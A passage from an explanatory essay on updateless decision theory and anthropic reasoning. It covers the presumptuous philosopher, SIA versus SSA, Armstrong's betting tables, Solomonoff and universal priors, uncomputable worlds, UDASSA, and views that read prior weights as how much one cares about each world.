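The first version of UDT chose an output for one input at a time, which Dai corrected in February 2010. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out the corrected version, in which the agent chooses a whole policy before looking at its input. The change matters if, for example, button C is removed, the rooms are numbered 1 and 2, and you succeed if you press A in room 1 and B in room 2, or the other way round. If you look at your number first, you cannot tell which button is better without knowing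 what you would do in the other room. But you can choose one of the two good policies before looking, and your copy, who runs the same program, will choose the same one.

Dai wrote the 2009 post from the standpoint of an AI that can read its own source code, and software can actually be in these situations. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that it is clear what an AI agent with imperfect recall will and will not remember, whereas human memory is hard to predict. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), agents run simulations of themselves, and a simulated agent cannot recall its earlier selves higher up in the chain of simulations. The paper mentions several competing rules for what such an agent should believe about where it is, including generalised versions of the thirder and double-halfer positions. Most of them agree as long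 as the agent never faces the same decision twice without knowing it.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that an AI agent should judge its choices by their effect on expected utility calculated from before the game began, much as UDT does. Judging from the agent's current position might suit humans, who care about their current selves, but it requires the agent to have beliefs about being in situations that its own policy rules out.

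*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which concentrates on forgetful agents like the absent-minded driver, notes that their best strategy can also require randomising. The vaccine game without button C or room numbers is a simple example. If you and your copy both follow a fixed rule, you get the same vaccine and succeed half the time. If each of you tosses a coin, you get different vaccines half the time, and the chance of success rises to 3/4.

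### The presumptuous philosopher

The experimenter in these games decides how many copies there are, but in cosmology the number of observers can depend on which theory is true. There are two well-known rules for reasoning about such cases. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all observers of your kind who actually exist. In Sleeping Beauty, SIA leads to the thirder's answer and SSA to the halfer's.

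The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment as an objection to SIA. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, which their evidence supports equally. Under the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and under the second, a trillion times as many. They are about to run a simple experiment to find out which is right when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. SIA implies that the philosopher is right, but settling a question of physics this way seems absurd.

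Under SSA the theories remain equally likely, but SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument, which is awkward. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, that you find these equally likely, and that you are roughly the 100 billionth. SSA treats you as drawn at random from everyone who will ever live, so you are a thousand times more likely to have exactly that place if the total is 200 billion, and you should be nearly certain that humanity will end early. SIA cancels this effect by first favoring the larger total by a factor of a thousand, because it contains more people.

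In September 2009 Dai turned Bostrom's story into a decision. The experiment costs $1. If the physicists skip it and wrongly assume the larger universe, a power plant built on the wrong theory will blow up and kill someone. To have one currency, let a death count as a loss of $10 million. With SIA, the credence in the smaller universe is about one in a trillion:

Run the experiment: −$1
Skip it: one trillionth × −$10 million = −$0.00001

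So the physicists should skip it. If they instead gave each theory a credence of 1/2, skipping it would cost $5 million on average, and they should pay the dollar.

A UDT agent leaves both weights at 1/2 but notices that many others are making the same choice. If n groups of physicists face it in the smaller universe, a trillion times n face it in the larger one:

All run it: 1/2 × n × (−$1) + 1/2 × (a trillion × n) × (−$1), or about −$500 billion × n
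All skip it: 1/2 × n × (−$10 million) = −$5 million × n

Skipping is better by a factor of 100,000, the same as under SIA. But this result comes from adding up everyone's dollars. An agent who cares instead about the average loss per group would pay, because running the experiment then costs $1 and skipping it costs $5 million. So would someone who thinks no number of saved dollars can make up for a death. Dai compared the choice to Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether one person's torture is worse than a speck of dust in the eye for each of an enormous number of people.

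This is what Dai meant by saying that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. Dai saw three possible responses. People with firm views about how to reason and weak views about ethics can adjust their ethics to fit, or they can do the reverse if their moral views are firmer. The third response is to argue that beliefs should not be tied so closely to values, which would make the whole approach misguided. Dai admitted to going back and forth between the first two, but thought UDT was probably the right approach.

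The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers to keep the ethics separate from the question of what to believe, arguing that people who do not share the ethical assumptions can still wonder whether they live in an infinite universe. Carlsmith thinks that SIA is better than SSA and that the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion may be worth accepting. Carlsmith compares it to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Both conclusions are unpleasant, but each follows from a simple theory, and the attempts to avoid them have worse results. The presumptuous philosopher also reasons much as a thirder does about Sleeping Beauty, only with larger numbers.

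That last point is the strongest, because it is hard to accept the argument for two wakings and reject it for a trillion. Carlsmith does not fully accept the conclusion, though, and larger numbers cause problems. Someone can always claim that even more copies of you are hidden in your closet, and can raise the number faster than you can lower your credence. A commenter on Dai's post imagined an endless list of theories, each with half the prior of the one before and vastly more observers. If each has a trillion times as many, its weight under SIA is half a trillion times that of the one before. The weights then add up to infinity, so you cannot rescale them into credences.

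### Whose winnings count

Slepnev, who had written a short explanation of UDT, came to think that the theory "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". He wrote this in February 2011 in the comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, a post arguing that people should replace questions about what to expect with questions about what to choose. An ordinary person has preferences about their own future, such as wanting a high chance of chocolate. A UDT agent needs preferences about the entire universe, including whether an extra copy of itself with slightly worse chocolate makes things better or worse. Slepnev thought such preferences might be much harder to work out than a probability.

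Dai answered that the September 2009 post had already said this, so nobody was hiding anything. Slepnev was not satisfied and argued that if you went through many experiments in which someone copied you, you would see some results more often than others, and there should be a fact about how often.

Dai offered a counterexample. In each round, the experimenter makes two copies of a person labelled A, and each of the three people guesses whether they are A. The experimenter then reveals the labels and makes a further copy of each person, and that copy eats a cake if the person guessed right. Everyone except A then disappears, and the next round begins. The survivor remembers being A every time. Yet "not A" is the better guess, because if all three people guess it, two cakes are eaten per round instead of one. Slepnev objected that killing observers to change the frequencies was cheating, and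 that a third of all the people who learn their label are A. That count fits the cake results, but it relies on a rule for how to count people, which the survivor could not have derived from the frequencies they remember.

The most detailed account of how such preferences affect decisions is that of Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, who describes the theory as an anthropic version of UDT. In one of Armstrong's cases, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads, either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White with equal probability, and creates both if it lands tails. Everyone the machine creates may buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 on tails. They reason identically, so if one buys, all do. What Beauty should pay depends on what she cares about:

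| What Beauty cares about | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's winnings, added up | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Everyone's winnings, averaged | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) | 1/2 |
| Her own winnings, counting 0 if she does not exist | 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Her own winnings, or Snow White's if only Snow White exists | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) | 1/2 |

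The prices match the credences in tails under SIA and SSA, although nobody in the table uses either rule. SSA's problem of choosing a reference class also has a counterpart here. If Beauty averages over ten outsiders as well as the people the machine creates, the most she will pay rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches two-thirds of a pound as more outsiders are included.

Armstrong applies this to a presumptuous philosopher who has a trillion trillion times as many counterparts in the larger universe. If there were only one such philosopher in each universe, the argument would fail, because any given observer in the larger one would be that much less likely to be the philosopher. An altruist who adds up everyone's winnings will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. A selfish philosopher, who doesn't care what the others win, will bet only at even odds.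 Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox.

It largely does for the altruist. But the selfish philosopher's even odds fit only the last row of the table. By Armstrong's own method, a philosopher who assigns a value of 0 to any universe without them should bet at the same extreme odds as the altruist. So to set their odds, selfish people also have to decide what they want in worlds where they do not exist, and few people have an opinion on that. Armstrong takes this difficulty as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept.

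### Dai's doubts

Dai has become less confident in UDT, and in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) is "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". UDT at first seemed to solve several problems at once, including anthropic reasoning, and nobody knew that the remaining ones would stay open for so long. One of those is the conversion of anthropic reasoning into ethics. Dai asks whether rival views about anthropic reasoning are really different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from.

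Another problem is that UDT's preferences can't refer to "I". They are about how whole worlds turn out, so a UDT agent can want the original or the copy to have the chocolate, but it can't simply want "me" to have it. Dai has explained that leaving out words like "I" made the theory easier to think about, which seemed like a great advantage until it occurred to Dai that humans plausibly do have values that refer to "me". UDT also assumes an agent that knows its own source code, which no human does.

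UDT agents can also do worse than simpler ones. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. In a population of 90 percent UDT agents and 10 percent causal decision theorists, whom nobody can tell apart, the UDT agents cooperate because they will mostly meet one another. They average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. The causal decision theorists defect because a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does. They average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, so they have no reason to wish they were UDT agents.

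One researcher replied that these problems were less open than Dai thought. On the missing "I", the researcher argued that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so anyone who favours themselves over their copies is irrational, like someone who reverses their plans for next week when next week comes. This argument is persuasive for someone who goes to sleep and wakes as two people, but less so for Snow White, who did not exist before the coin landed and so could not have committed to anything. Dai, who had by then mostly moved from decision theory to metaphilosophy, was not persuaded that the problems were close to a solution.

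## Where the first weights on possible worlds come from

Every calculation so far started from weights given in the example: a fair coin, two equally likely vaccines, two theories with equal support. A UDT agent depends on its starting weights even more than other agents do, because it never revises them. But an agent that has observed nothing, such as an AI in the first moment of its first run, isn't given any weights, and it must weight every possible world before it can learn anything. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a post from December 2009, Dai discusses four interpretations of those first weights, each of which Dai had considered or held at some point.

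### Four readings of a weight

On the mainstream view, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real. He adds that most possible worlds contain no life, so we would have been very lucky that the real one does. He also argues that an agent that has observed nothing knows nothing about whatever process made one world real, so it has no basis for its beliefs.

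On another view, all possible worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in. Before you have observed anything, you have no reason to favour one world over another, yet you cannot always weight them equally. When a commenter suggested equal weights, Dai asked what would happen if there were one possible world for each whole number. The weights must add up to 1, but equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Another commenter proposed spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range, but then the probabilities depend on which quantity you spread it over. For example, if worlds differ only in the size of a square with sides between 0 and 1, an even spread over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is shorter than 1/2, while an even spread over areas gives 1/4.

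A third possibility is that worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is. People who hold this view sometimes speak of "reality fluid". Dai objects, much as he does to the first view, that it seems arbitrary for some worlds to be more real than others, and that an agent that has observed nothing could not know which ones are more real.

The last reading is that all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much you care about each. Only the product of weight and value affects the choice in an expected utility calculation, so a weight can represent caring instead of likelihood. Giving a coin even odds then means caring equally about what happens in the worlds where it lands heads and the worlds where it lands tails. Dai admits that this reading adds another hard problem to those already classed under "values", where it may never be solved. He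 also admits that the weights are still arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

Dai leans towards reading the first weights as how much one cares about each possible world, because this reading tolerates arbitrariness best and also suits updateless decision theory (UDT). The first weights should express total ignorance, but anyone who writes down particular weights puts some information into them. One might answer that nobody starts from total ignorance, since evolution has built useful expectations into our genes. Dai replies that we can trust those expectations only so far as evolution resembles Bayesian updating, which raises the question of what prior evolution started from.

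A commenter on Matolcsi's 2026 post *Probabilities are not the right concept* objected that they expect the sun to rise tomorrow because they find the norms behind induction intuitive, not because they care more about worlds with a sunrise. Beliefs and preferences could both lack an objective basis and still be different. This seems right as a description of how people think, but Dai's reading is more plausible as an account of the role these weights play in decisions.

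### Why not care only about pleasant worlds?

If the weights are a matter of preference, any choice of weights seems to be allowed. A commenter on Dai's post asked whether a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste, and why anyone should not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, with all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that the first weights would be a question for moral philosophy, but that rationality would still govern everything after that, since the right decisions follow lawfully from your preferences. You don't adopt the wishful prior because it doesn't match your preferences, which is also why you don't decide to value every outcome infinitely.

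The commenter was not satisfied, and asked why they should pay special attention to worlds with simple laws. There are infinitely many worlds in which they win without trying, and infinitely many in which success depends on how much of their skin is covered in red body paint. Dai asked whether they would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if they saw a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he argued, they already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter agreed that this was a good point and went away to think about it.

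This is a good reply to someone who already behaves sensibly, but it gives someone who would buy the tickets no reason not to. Dai could offer that person only moral arguments, and concedes that these are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality. The reply also does not help much with an AI, because most people already act as if simple worlds matter more, but an AI will do so only if its design or training makes it.

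### A prior that favours simplicity

The best-known way to make "simple worlds" precise is the universal prior, the basis of Solomonoff induction. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that would produce everything you observe. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s, written so that no program is the beginning of another, and a reference machine runs them. The weight of a string of observations x is then:

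Weight of x = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x

A program's weight is 2^(−length), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. Laws of nature under which the sun always rises take less code than the same laws with an exception for 1 June, so they start with more weight. Observations then change the weights by ordinary Bayesian updating. No computer can calculate these weights exactly, but supporters regard them as an ideal to approximate.

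*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, which Dai posted in 2012, asks among other things whether this notion of simplicity is objective. A small example from its comments has only three programs, 0, 10 and 110. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8, so rescaling gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Let each program stand for a world, and let a second machine swap the meanings of 0 and 110:

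| World | First machine | Weight | Second machine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Bigfoot anywhere | 0 | 4/7 | 110 | 1/7 |
| Bigfoot in a remote forest | 10 | 2/7 | 10 | 2/7 |
| Bigfoot in the next room | 110 | 1/7 | 0 | 4/7 |

Full-sized machines can differ in the same way. The usual defence is that any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, switching machines can lower a weight by at most a factor of 2^1000. As one commenter noted, about 1,000 bits of evidence can make up for that.

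The evidence may not arrive in time. Matolcsi imagines a machine with a very short program for the ordinary laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door at this moment. Everything you have seen so far fits that program as well as it fits the ordinary laws, so none of it counts against Bigfoot. The mathematics limits how often a machine can cause such errors in the long run, but that doesn't help you decide whether to open the door now.

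Someone in the 2012 discussion suggested averaging over all possible machines, but that requires weights on the machines, which raises the original question again. Another commenter was content to pick a machine that looked simple, such as Turing's own, and guessed that it was within a few thousand bits of the right one, "whatever that means". Most people would probably do the same, but this relies on the human sense of simplicity that the formula was supposed to replace.

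### A box that no program could imitate

The universal prior also leaves out every world that no program could produce. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that advanced aliens contact Earth and tell us that some laws of physics are not computable. They sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, which means a box can tell whether any given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can do this in every case. The aliens provide a free sample that answers one question an hour, and our best scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no errors.

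A person might start with a credence of one in a billion that the aliens are telling the truth. If the only alternative is that the box is guessing, each correct answer doubles the odds, so 30 correct answers raise the credence to about 1/2 and 40 raise it to about 0.999. An agent with the universal prior starts with a credence of zero, because no program produces a world with a genuine box. Updating only rescales that zero, so no number of correct answers can raise it.

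The most useful reply came from a commenter in 2012, who pointed out that such an agent could still learn to use the box. A computer can follow the rule "trust the box", and programs that do so would predict well. They would therefore gain weight, and the agent would come to rely on the box without ever believing in it. This works for every answer the agent can check. But when the box reports that a program will run forever, nobody can ever finish checking, and those are the answers people would most want from a box. Dai's post leaves open whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice even if it leads to beliefs we would consider wrong.

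Building a halting box into the reference machine only moves the problem to more powerful devices. Dai's 2012 version of the argument uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own statements. Whatever language a prior uses to describe worlds, that language cannot describe a device that decides all of its statements, so the prior gives the device no weight. One commenter thought zero was the right weight, because a device that could answer questions about itself would lead to a contradiction. Dai replied that this device answers questions only about the logic, which cannot describe the device. Dai wanted either a method that gives such devices some weight or a principled reason to give them none, but had neither.

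This assumption matters for AI because people might build it in. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warned that an AI programmed with this prior would be "forever stuck" with the idea that uncomputable phenomena cannot exist, whatever it observed. Bruno Marchal, another member of the mailing list, found this mysterious, since even a simple formal theory of whole numbers can prove that some things are not computable. But an AI could prove every theorem about the halting problem and still give no weight to the possibility that a box on the table solves it. Human scientists who had ruled out such boxes could change their minds, but an AI that only updates a fixed prior could not. Nobody writes an explicit prior into today's language models, so the warning applies most directly to designs that have one.

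### Weighting moments instead of worlds

Dai's 2007 message was one of two about giving up UDASSA. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption", the rule that you should treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, according to their weights. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, seems to have reinvented the idea in 2011, and Dai then told him it had been Dai's main approach to anthropic reasoning until UDT.

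The idea follows fairly naturally from Solomonoff induction. A program that outputs your observations has to do more than generate a world, because it must also pick out which observations in that world are yours. UDASSA's supporters therefore expect the shortest program to have two parts, one for the world and a pointer to the observer:

Weight of a moment ≈ 2^−(length of the world program + length of the pointer)

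In the same world, a moment with a 20-bit pointer has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit pointer. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), a related programme in the foundations of physics, also puts the question of what you should expect to experience next ahead of what the world is like.

The pointer helps with infinite worlds. If infinitely many people have experiences just like yours, you can't give each an equal chance of being you, but UDASSA gives most of them such long pointers that their total weight stays finite. The pointer also helps with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of drifting atoms and have false memories. If the universe lasts forever after its stars burn out, there will be infinitely many of these, and simple counting suggests that you are one. Locating a particular one in all that time seems to take an enormous pointer, but one of Matolcsi's readers found a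 shorter one, which points to an ordinary brain and adds an instruction to find its first copy among the drifting atoms. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight, which is still small enough to ignore for most purposes.

Christiano also liked how UDASSA handles a computer being split. Suppose a mind runs on a computer with wires two atoms thick, and somebody slices it into two computers with wires one atom thick. Anyone who counts minds must say when one became two. Under UDASSA, each layer has a pointer to it both before and after the cut, so nothing important changes.

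Carlsmith thinks the universal prior may be a good idea but doubts that it does much for anthropic reasoning. If thicker wires mean more weight, you should apparently pay a lot to run on them, even though you would notice no difference. Carlsmith also considers someone who wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory in between. Say that the pointer contains the room number in binary, 1 or 10, and that each extra digit divides the weight by three, as it does on the machine Carlsmith uses. You should then be 75 percent sure that you are in room 1. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 looks worth taking:

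0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5

But you wake in both rooms, so every run of the experiment costs you $40.

A supporter can reply that the shortest pointer probably has nothing to do with room numbers. Carlsmith answers that nobody knows what it does involve. If a coin toss creates 10 people on heads and 90 on tails, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives it 1/2. UDASSA's answer depends on the shortest way to single out each person, on a machine that nobody has specified. This is a more serious problem than the strange bet, because the attractive results also depend on guesses about the shortest pointer, so supporters can't easily claim those either.

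Dai left UDASSA for different reasons, set out in two 2007 messages that Dai reposted in 2019 in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The first describes a mad scientist who has scanned your brain into a computer. You can't escape, but the scientist will support your family if you correctly guess whether a ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, the scientist makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. Across the ten equally likely rolls, 91 copies of you answer after a 0 and nine after another number, so the self-selection assumption gives 0 a probability of 0.91. Dai would still guess "not 0", because that guess wins support for the family in nine cases out of ten.

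Commenters defended UDASSA in two ways. One reply is that 0.91 may be the right credence, and you need only remember that the family gets paid once however many copies guess correctly. The same adjustment lets both thirders and halfers bet sensibly in Sleeping Beauty. The other is that UDASSA may never have implied 0.91, because singling out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 more bits, which cancels the effect of their number and brings the answer back to 0.1. Both replies are reasonable, so the case does not refute UDASSA, but it does support Dai's narrower point that you can make the right choice without using the weight of your own moment. Dai thought using that weight seemed natural because, without mind copying, it is proportional to the weight of the outcomes you affect.

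The second message adds two problems: the choice of machine is arbitrary, and uncomputable worlds are neglected. Dai had tried to fix the second problem by weighting worlds according to the length of their description in set theory, which covers far more of mathematics. But there are many set theories to choose from, and this approach would still leave out a device that could decide every statement of set theory. By then Dai saw less need for objective weights, because if nothing draws you at random from all moments, the weights can represent how much you care about different outcomes. This is the fourth reading, which Dai reached two years before setting out all four.

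### Asking for the decision instead

Matolcsi takes that reading further. *Probabilities are not the right concept* first tries to define a probability as the odds at which you would bet either way, and finds that the answer depends on the prize. Money will not do for the probability of hyperinflation, because ten dollars would be worth little if you won. Chocolate avoids that, but it gives odd results for Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that at each waking she can choose to get a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one with probability p. If she thinks that two identical chocolates, both forgotten, are no better than one, she is indifferent when:

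1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (2p − p²)

This gives p ≈ 0.38, which is neither of the famous answers. If two chocolates are exactly twice as good as one, p is 1/3. Matolcsi's best candidate for a prize is a happy planet appearing far away. Even that prize doesn't work for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because someone must first decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

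Matolcsi therefore still assigns probabilities to questions like whether it will rain, assuming the world is physical and not a simulation. For the other questions, Matolcsi declines to give a number and asks what exactly the bet is, or what there is to decide.

Several commenters thought this gave up too much. One argued that the faults of Solomonoff induction are no reason to abandon probability in general. Another pointed out that when we wonder about Bigfoot, we are guessing whether Bigfoot is in the room, not what an ideal predictor would say. This commenter gave the example of a thousand binary digits that happen to be the start of pi. An ideal predictor would be nearly certain of the next digit, but a person who doesn't recognize the sequence can reasonably say 50:50. A third objected that you should have good reasons to bet one way rather than another, and that a definition in terms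 of bets leaves those reasons out. This third objection seems the hardest to answer, because choosing a bet about an unfamiliar world requires weights of some kind.

Matolcsi does supply weights in the last post of the sequence, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, but they express only how much someone cares. One reason not to treat them as facts about reality is that people could then manipulate them. If moments with short pointers were more real, every civilisation would have reason to build the largest golden obelisk in the universe, so that "the people by the largest obelisk" would pick it out. Someone whose weights only express care can choose to ignore the obelisk. The more worrying case is a reasoner that uses the universal prior to make an important prediction. Another civilisation could run many easily located simulations of reasoners in that position, until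 most of the weight fell on the simulations, and then control what the simulated reasoners see next. Christiano and others call the prior malign for this reason.

Matolcsi does not especially care about simple worlds, and guesses that they deserve about 0.1 percent of the weight. Much of the rest goes to worlds that are, for example, unusually dramatic or beautiful. Matolcsi still expects to behave normally, although this resembles the wishful thinker's prior. "Get a sword if you have seen dragons, and otherwise don't" is a good policy for someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them, and Matolcsi has seen no dragons so far. A person in a world that looks simple can affect the simple worlds directly, but can affect the dramatic ones only if, for some hidden reason, a simple-looking world is a good place to do it from. Matolcsi gives that a 0.1 percent chance, then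 reduces this to a quarter because the scenario is contrived. The simple worlds then account for 0.1 parts of influence and everything else for about 0.025, which gives the simple worlds 80 percent of the total. Further adjustments, mainly for not knowing what would help the other worlds, raise this to 99 percent.

Matolcsi says that the numbers are made up, and worries about being able to adjust the weights to get any desired answer to a dilemma. The wishful thinker could also raise a harder case, a world that has looked simple until now but where the dragons arrive tomorrow. Nothing anyone has observed reduces their influence there. Matolcsi can set such a world aside only by caring less about it because it is contrived, which is an informal version of the preference for simplicity that Solomonoff induction was meant to formalize.
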